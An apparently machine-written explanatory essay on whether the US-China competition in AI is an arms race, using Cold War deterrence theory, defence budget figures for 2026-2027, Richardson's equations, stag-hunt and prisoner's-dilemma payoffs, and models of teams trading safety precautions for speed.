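# Arms races in AI, and whether technological competition can be stabilised, bounded or made unplayable

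## What an arms race is and who is competing in AI

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power quickly and largely in response to one another. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, military officers and company executives have used the phrase for artificial intelligence (AI), above all for the contest between the United States and China to build the most capable systems. The central question is whether rivals who each fear losing can still make that contest safe, limit it, or make winning it pointless. Scholars of war developed most of the vocabulary for such questions during the Cold War, with ships, bombers and missiles in mind.

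### Four terms from the study of war

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Britain and Germany were in a naval arms race from 1898 to 1912, each building battleships in response to the other. The United States also enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, but Huntington did not count this as an arms race because he could find no foreign power whose actions explained the expansion.

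This kind of race can happen without an aggressor. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a neighbour's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British government intended.

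Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Jervis thought this varied, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and its relaxed posture alarms others less. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost invariably compete as a result. If Rosato is right, goodwill between Washington and Beijing would not end a race in AI, and any remedy would have to work while the two governments still distrust each other.

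Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they would gain from it. The threat can be implicit. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gives the example of an American secretary of state announcing that the country will "fight" for its "rights" in Berlin. This statement deters only if the other side thinks it might be true.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, so owning the bomb is not enough. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He estimated a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million, even if the aircraft were spread across ten heavily sheltered sites. A surviving bomber would still have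 to receive the order, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy a target that might itself be sheltered.

### Why a lead in AI might bring military power

States compete over whatever makes them powerful at the time. According to Huntington, they competed over money in the seventeenth century, territory in the eighteenth, and then industry and armaments. The US government now treats AI as the next source of power.

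The AI in question is mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main physical ingredient is compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

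A lead in AI can slowly produce military power by strengthening the economy. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. If AI follows that precedent, a lead is well worth having, but the benefits would take decades. They would go to the country that uses the technology most widely, which need not be the one with the best model.

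The fast route makes talk of a race urgent. AI systems already do much of the programming used to build the next ones. If this process accelerated into what Rendall and colleagues call an "intelligence explosion", a lead of months might grow until no rival could catch up. Some analysts fear that the leader could then design new biological weapons, locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

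A small, early example from computer security suggests that a lead in AI can have military value and still be short. In 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) estimated that the United States would have such a tool for at least six months before China did. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months.

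It is still unclear whether a longer or more decisive lead is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against a superintelligence, and other writers who expect spies to erase any advantage. Sceptics add that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and manufactured. But governments act on their fears, so a false belief that the winner takes everything can still start a race.

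### Three competitions under one name

People use "the AI race" for three contests with different entrants and different prizes.

Armed forces are competing to put AI to use, the United States most openly. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a plan for an "AI-first warfighting force". During the war with Iran that year, US forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir data platform, used alongside Anthropic's Claude model. Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, according to figures Ferguson quotes, and a programme named GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's role in the Iran campaign but still frightened America's adversaries. China's armed forces are the main rival, and AI already makes drones more lethal in the war between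 Russia and Ukraine. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre called the military contest an "adoption competition". AI takes roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and he argues that the advantage goes to the military whose organisational culture can absorb the technology.

A different contest is over which state has the most capable general-purpose AI, and the only serious entrants are the United States and China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's intentions are less clear, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign in its public conduct of a sprint for superintelligence. Its frontier models are months behind those of the United States and it lacks the most advanced chips, though Ferguson puts it ahead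 in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres. Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, are not contenders but control supplies on which the contest depends.

Companies, meanwhile, compete for customers and investors. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that the leading firms are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. Challengers include Meta and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Ferguson counted around five real competitors in June, perhaps as few as two and at most a dozen. He also estimates that if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invest $9 trillion over five years, the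 top of the range he considers, they will need about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10 per cent return. Needing that much revenue gives them a strong reason to win customers before their rivals do.

The three kinds of competition are easy to confuse because the same firms and models are involved in each. Claude is a commercial product, an American asset in the rivalry with China, and part of a targeting system. Companies also have an interest in blurring the distinctions between them. In May 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that rules on AI would help China gain superiority.

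But a remedy for one contest may not affect the others. A government can order its own companies to slow down, much as financial regulators halt trading when prices move too fast. No authority can order the United States and China to slow down; as Scharre observes, cooperation between states has to come from the states themselves. And a pact between the two governments on superintelligence might not limit how fast their armies automate. People also disagree about whether "arms race" is the right name for any of these contests.

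### Stabilised, bounded, unplayable

An arms race is stabilised when it continues but neither side gains by striking first or suddenly speeding up. It is bounded when the rivals stay within limits on what they build, how much, or how fast. It is unplayable once neither side can expect a lasting gain from moving ahead.

Suppose two states each have 100 missiles standing in the open. Each missile carries three warheads, and each warhead can destroy one missile on the ground. Whoever fires first needs only 34 missiles to disarm the other, and has 66 left over. Even if neither government wants a war, each has to worry that the other will fire first. Wohlstetter compared this position to a gun duel in an old Western, where shooting first offers the only reasonable hope of surviving.

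If both states move their missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, firing first no longer disarms anyone. A crash programme does not help either, since a state that doubles its force to 200 still faces 100 missiles it cannot destroy. The race is stabilised, though both states can still build more missiles, perhaps for prestige or bargaining power.

In the earlier example of missiles in the open, a treaty that caps each side at 50 missiles would bound the race. But if each side fits six warheads to every missile, a disarming strike takes only nine missiles, down from 34, so the smaller forces are in more danger than the larger ones were.

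For the race to become unplayable, something has to cancel each advance. If both states could buy a reliable interceptor that cost a tenth as much as the warhead it stops, a state that added missiles would keep its advantage only until the other added interceptors, and soon neither would see a reason to build more. Wohlstetter noted that leakproof defences on both sides would make deterrence impossible but also unimportant, because a strategic war would do relatively little harm. Both sides must have the interceptor, because a state that held it alone could attack without fear of retaliation.

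In a stabilised AI race, the United States and China would keep improving their models, but neither would gain by sabotaging the other's data centres or by rushing ahead. A bounded race might cap the compute used to train a model. In an unplayable race, any advance that gave one country a lead would spread to the other before the leader could turn it into lasting power.

It is possible to have either stability or limits on weapons without the other. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, described a kind of arms control that makes retaliatory forces more secure and less prone to accident without necessarily reducing them. In the mathematical model of a missile war in Intriligator and Brito (1984), *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on the weapons each side starts and finishes with.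 They concluded that the growth in US and Soviet arsenals during the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Under most of the alternative assumptions that other modellers tried, an arms race is unlikely to produce stable peace, and mutual cuts to moderate levels do not appear to add to the danger.

Intriligator and Brito also found that a race to build better weapons can make crises less stable, whereas Huntington had thought such races were safer than races to build more weapons. The disagreement is directly relevant to AI because rivals compete more over how capable their systems are than over how many they own.

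SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, is a historical counterpart to the treaty with 50 missiles. TIME's *A New Approach to Arms Control* faulted it for counting delivery vehicles just as each came to carry more warheads, and more accurate ones. The essay warned that, with the weapons of the day, deep cuts in launchers could increase the danger of surprise attack.

Weak forces also make cheating more tempting. Wohlstetter argued that when the agreed arsenals are small and vulnerable, a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding a few weapons, and no workable inspection scheme could rule that out. Inspection is easier when forces are well protected, because a few hidden weapons change little. It is harder still for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. A limit that is safe only when nobody hides anything would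 therefore be a poor one to rely on.

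## Whether the AI competition is an arms race

Most remedies for arms races assume that two rivals are arming against each other, so that restraint by one would make restraint easier for the other. A pact between the United States and China would do little to limit American spending that has causes other than their rivalry. Scholars therefore look for four things before they call a competition an arms race: identifiable rivals, a build-up by each in response to the other, abnormally fast growth in military effort, and a military purpose.

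In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace set a threshold for how fast military spending must grow to count as an arms race, and Scharre applied his standard to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, by Wallace's standard, they grow by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent. Two or more states of roughly equal strength must do this at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none.

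| Test | Armed forces adopting AI | States seeking the most capable AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified rivals | Yes, chiefly the United States and China | Yes, the United States and China | Yes, a handful of firms |
| Response to each other | In part | Clear in US statements, uncertain in China | Yes |
| Abnormally fast growth | In the US request for 2027, but probably not in what Congress will fund | Yes, mostly in private money | Yes, in private money |
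| Military purpose | Yes | In part | Mostly commercial |

### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre accepted in 2021 that the United States and China were comparable rivals whose policies depended on each other, but he disputed that their competition in AI had the military purpose or the spending growth of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of its uses are civilian. Military spending on it was also small. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Including private investment would make the figure much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons.

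The general-purpose argument is weaker than the spending argument, because two armies can compete over a technology even if it has thousands of civilian uses. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) also compares AI to electricity, but concludes that there will be many AI arms races, with a blurred line between civilian and military uses. *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity changed armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, suggests that AI could also transform them profoundly.

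### Military spending in 2025 and 2026

The figures behind the spending argument have changed. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the increase at about 42 per cent, and the White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) compares it to the increases just before the Second World War. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, about 4 per cent of the total. Of this, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that the Pentagon would build over several years.

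The request for autonomous weapons grew even faster. The Defense Autonomous Working Group, a Pentagon office, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls this apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

Congress looks unlikely to provide most of this money. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts government-owned AI computing centres in the same $350 billion reconciliation request. Newsroom America's *Senate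 appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November a bill of that size was "not going to happen". McDougall's *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026) also described such a bill as unlikely to survive the midterm elections.

Without the $350 billion, the Pentagon's total would be about $1.1 trillion. Its figures imply a 2026 total of roughly $1.02 trillion, so the increase would be about 8 per cent before adjusting for inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

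Spending on autonomous weapons would still pass the growth test. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the working group an additional $3 billion, 13 times its 2026 budget. But spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base, and Wallace looked at total military spending to distinguish arms races from ordinary modernisation.

Wallace's test also requires a second state to be racing. China announced defence budget increases of 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. It does not publish how much of the budget goes to AI.

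The American build-up also has causes other than China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, and adds that US operations in 2026 showed how low munitions stocks were. The clearest link to China is that the autonomous weapons office took over Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific.

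States can also respond to each other indirectly, by learning from wars fought by others. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and are likely to speed up the competition. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. Kempkey et al. think that "arms race dynamics are already observable".

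Charles Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that AI is now central to military power, and he expects it to control ships, tanks, mines and missiles as well as drones. If he is right, a separate budget line for AI will capture less and less of military spending on it. As evidence, he reports that Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers between 8 and 15 million, while an American plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. The Chinese figure covers all drones, not just military ones, so it is better evidence of what China could build in a war than of a military build-up.

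American ambitions have since grown. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions later. He described the roughly $50 billion he wanted as a one-time investment, whereas an arms race normally means increases year after year.

In June 2026 Trump directed every national security agency to adopt AI faster, but the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed contained no dedicated funding for AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, calls for Congress to add some. His company sells such software to the military, so he has a financial interest in the funding, but the gap he describes between orders and money is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

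Scharre's figure of 0.7 per cent is therefore out of date, but his conclusion about the armed forces mostly holds. The US administration has requested growth on the scale of an arms race, but Congress has not yet approved that much, and China's published budget does not yet show comparable growth.

The competition can be dangerous even when spending is low. Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, but he allowed that "arms race" might fit in a looser sense, the one biologists use for predators and prey that evolve against each other, each getting faster without gaining on the other. If one army's machines react faster than people can, its rival may feel it has to automate too, and both end up with less control over a war and no lasting advantage. This could happen even if AI took up only 1 per cent of a defence budget. There are early signs of it in Ukraine, where both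 sides use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

Haste can also lead armed forces to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### Private money and military purpose

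Spending is growing fastest in the commercial contest, which is also the least military. At the top of the range Niall Ferguson considered, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would together invest an average of $1.8 trillion a year, more than the Pentagon's budget request for 2027. The firms respond to each other, but they are mostly building products for customers. Wallace's test counts only military spending, so by that test this contest is not an arms race, however fast investment grows.

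The contest between states for the most capable AI is hard to classify, but for now it is better described as a technology race with a military side than as an arms race. It depends on private investment, and companies own most of the data centres and models, though governments value them partly for their military uses. If the Pentagon builds its "sovereign AI arsenal", more of the spending will appear in military budgets.

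### Whether there is a finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", compares AI to the space race, which had a clear end point in the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no point at which one country has won, because whichever country leads, the other can keep going. In their view, the only lasting military victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission.

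Their main evidence is how quickly ideas spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Firms can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. When ideas spread this easily, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals.

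Leads in some technologies last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on chips. They distinguish these from AI because both depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. But frontier AI runs on chips that those machines help to make, so a lead in computing power could last much longer than a lead in algorithms, which may last for months. This is one reason the US government restricts chip sales.

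Self-accelerating AI research could create something closer to a finish line. Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. The follower could still reach the same point six months later, so the lead would become permanent only if the leader used those months to stop the follower, or if the acceleration kept increasing.

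Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would compound in this way. Returns on research usually diminish, and each equal improvement in AI models has so far required multiplying the computing power used. Limited supplies of chips, factories and electricity would eventually slow the leader while its rival went through the same acceleration. These objections count strongly against a permanent lead, but less against a temporary one large enough to be dangerous. A government that fears such a lead has a reason to race even if it does not believe the race has a finish line.

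### What Washington and Beijing are trying to do

Senior American officials say openly they are racing. The Action Plan makes "dominance" its main goal. Hegseth has said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI systems not doing what people intend. In September 2026 Trump played down calls to slow AI development.

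American conduct is less consistent. The 2024 proposal for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project came from a commission that advises Congress and cannot commit the government. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under some conditions. They also see less secrecy and looser control of technology in AI today than in the nuclear arms race. A government that believed superintelligence was close and would decide everything would probably not let a company sell its rival the means to build it.

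The evidence on China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is sprinting for superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a sprint is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This evidence concerns public conduct and would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

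China is competing in other ways. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes AI a national priority and includes a programme called "AI+" to spread the technology through the economy. Charles Ferguson reports that China is developing military drone swarms and leads the world in the software that controls them. These efforts are consistent with wanting to use AI widely and avoid dependence on the United States, but they do not show that China is racing to build superintelligence. Better chips and models would, however, help it do so if it later decided to.

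The American government describes itself as racing to build the most capable AI, while China's is building fast for possibly different reasons. If American leaders are wrong about China's aims, they may be taking risks to win a race that China has not entered.

### What calling it a race does

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling. In their account, American leaders announce a race and invest more, Chinese leaders see the investment as a threat and respond, and the Americans take that response as proof that the race was real all along. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

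The mechanism is plausible, but the effect of American rhetoric is hard to separate from the effect of American actions. China has other reasons to invest in AI, including economic growth and the chip restrictions. Arbel and Tokson do not name a Chinese programme that began because of American rhetoric. If Rosato is right that great powers almost always compete, changing the rhetoric would make little difference.

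The arms-race framing has a more visible effect on American politics. In 2025 technology lobbyists cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz used the same argument against European-style rules. Companies that want fewer rules benefit from the framing, as do arms makers and officials who want larger budgets. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) blames industry hype and military narratives for the view of AI as a contest that one side must lose. It would prefer countries to work on their place in global supply chains.

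People who want restraint have used the phrase too. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in an open letter against autonomous weapons. CEPA observes that people can declare an arms race to press for more spending or for measures against the risks. A speaker's interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to check it, because lobbyists for AI companies, for example, would have reason to talk about a Chinese challenge whether or not there was one.

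## Why rivals keep racing when both would prefer to stop

Two governments can keep racing even when neither exaggerates the threat and both would rather stop. Small mathematical models of how this happens leave out most of politics, but they help show when a promise would be enough to end a race.

### Richardson's equations

The British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations:

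dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky means that the first state builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax is the slowing effect of cost and fatigue, which grows with the state's own arsenal. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival, and a negative g stands for goodwill. For the second state, l, b and h play the same roles as k, a and g.

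The race settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning that drag outweighs reaction. Suppose k = l = 2, a = b = 3 and g = h = 1, and both states start with no arms. While their arsenals are the same size, x, each grows at a rate of 2x − 3x + 1, or 1 − x. The rate is 1 at the start, falls to a half when each state has half a unit, and reaches zero when each has 1 unit. If both have more than 1 unit, they cut back to 1.

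With k = l = 3 and a = b = 2, the speed becomes 3x − 2x + 1, or x + 1. It is 1 at the start, 2 when each state has 1 unit and 11 when each has 10, so the race accelerates without limit. Goodwill could still lead these states to disarm. If g = h = −1, the speed is x − 1, so states that begin with less than 1 unit each disarm completely, while states that begin with more arm without limit. A modest joint cut that took both states below 1 unit would turn a runaway race into disarmament.

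Jervis argues that reactions can be weak when defending is cheaper than attacking. A state can then restore its security by adding less than its rival added, the rival responds with still less, and the exchange dies out. Before 1914 most governments believed that attacking was cheaper, and they adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to each other's. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits that period well.

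The states in Richardson's model react to a rival's current arsenal without considering what the rival would do if they stopped. The equations also leave out secrecy, a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and weapons that might harm their maker. They measure arms by quantity, while rivals in AI compete mostly over quality.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory models choices that each side makes with the other's choice in mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

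| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by not building. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by not building. A therefore builds in either case, B reasons the same way, and both lose 1 when they could have had 0. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

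The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. With their numbers, the table looks like this:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
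|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, because its payoff is then 10 rather than 2, and races only if it expects B to race. The two equilibria are both holding back and both racing. If the lone racer's payoff were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

If A knew for certain that B would hold back, A would hold back too in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would still build, because it gains 1 by building when its rival is unarmed. Preventing this requires changing the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty of more than 1 for building.

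In a stag hunt, A does not need to be certain that B will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal when p is one ninth, so A should hold back if it thinks there is even a 12 per cent chance that B will too. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that inspection does not have to be close to perfect when both sides have much to lose from a race.

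That figure depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one to stop. If being left behind is worth −50 to A instead of 0, A needs to be about 86 per cent sure that B will stop too. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and he finds it in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who agree that a joint halt would be best can still disagree about whether to risk one, because they disagree about how bad it would be to stop alone.

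Jervis also points out that states face a harder problem than hunters do, because a government that sincerely wants to hold back cannot bind its successors, who may want something else.

Sometimes a government does not list cooperation among its options. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. As Jervis notes, he never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

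Repetition can make cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game goes on indefinitely, a state that exploits its rival now can expect retaliation later, and Jervis treats such a game much like a stag hunt. It is doubtful that this helps in AI, where one round might settle the contest and leave no later round in which to retaliate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a series of games and finds that repeated play makes the rivalry less stable, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once the games included existential risks that accumulate over time.

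### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis thought that two features of military technology largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This covers both cost, meaning whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of attack, and timing, meaning whether it is better to strike first or to wait. The other is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

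| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before the First World War resembled the doubly dangerous world only because its leaders misread military technology. They expected whoever moved first to win quickly. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks governments that understood this could have lived in the doubly stable world instead.

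Missiles show why the second feature matters. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities or destroy the rival's missiles in their silos, so each new one is a threat whatever its owner intends. Missiles on submarines are little use against other submarines, so if both sides rely on them, either can build more without forcing the other to respond. Jervis concedes that this fails if leaders think larger numbers bring political influence.

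Rivals cannot easily tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in OpenBSD, helps defenders repair them and intruders exploit them. Katzke and Futerman accept that military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. The size of a data centre would be a less useful clue if companies trained their commercial models there too.

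Whether AI favours attack is less clear. A system that could locate every enemy submarine would strongly favour attack, but a tool that every software company could use to repair its products might favour defence. Governments may have to decide before they know which side AI favours, and 1914 suggests that believing attack has the advantage can be as dangerous when the belief is wrong as when it is right.

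### Trading safety for speed

In the games above, a state either races or holds back, but developers of a risky technology also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

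A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, a small cut in precautions raises its chance of winning. The cut also raises the chance of disaster, but only if that team wins. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so the added risk of disaster shrinks while the gain in the chance of winning stays the same. The two effects balance when precaution equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or at full precaution if that figure exceeds 1.

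For a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability adds to the danger because teams can use it to judge when gambling is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning if it is careful, so it has reason to gamble. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

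Adding teams usually raises the risk, with one exception. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Reducing enmity lowers the risk more reliably. Among five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the table from 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

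These percentages are not forecasts, and one especially strong assumption behind them is that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably a small lead produces victory. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 20.

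More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy except when the race is highly decisive. With that knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the case they plot, secrecy becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

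They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States began to spend heavily and take more risks. The example fits the model only loosely, since by then the country also had the war as a reason to hurry.

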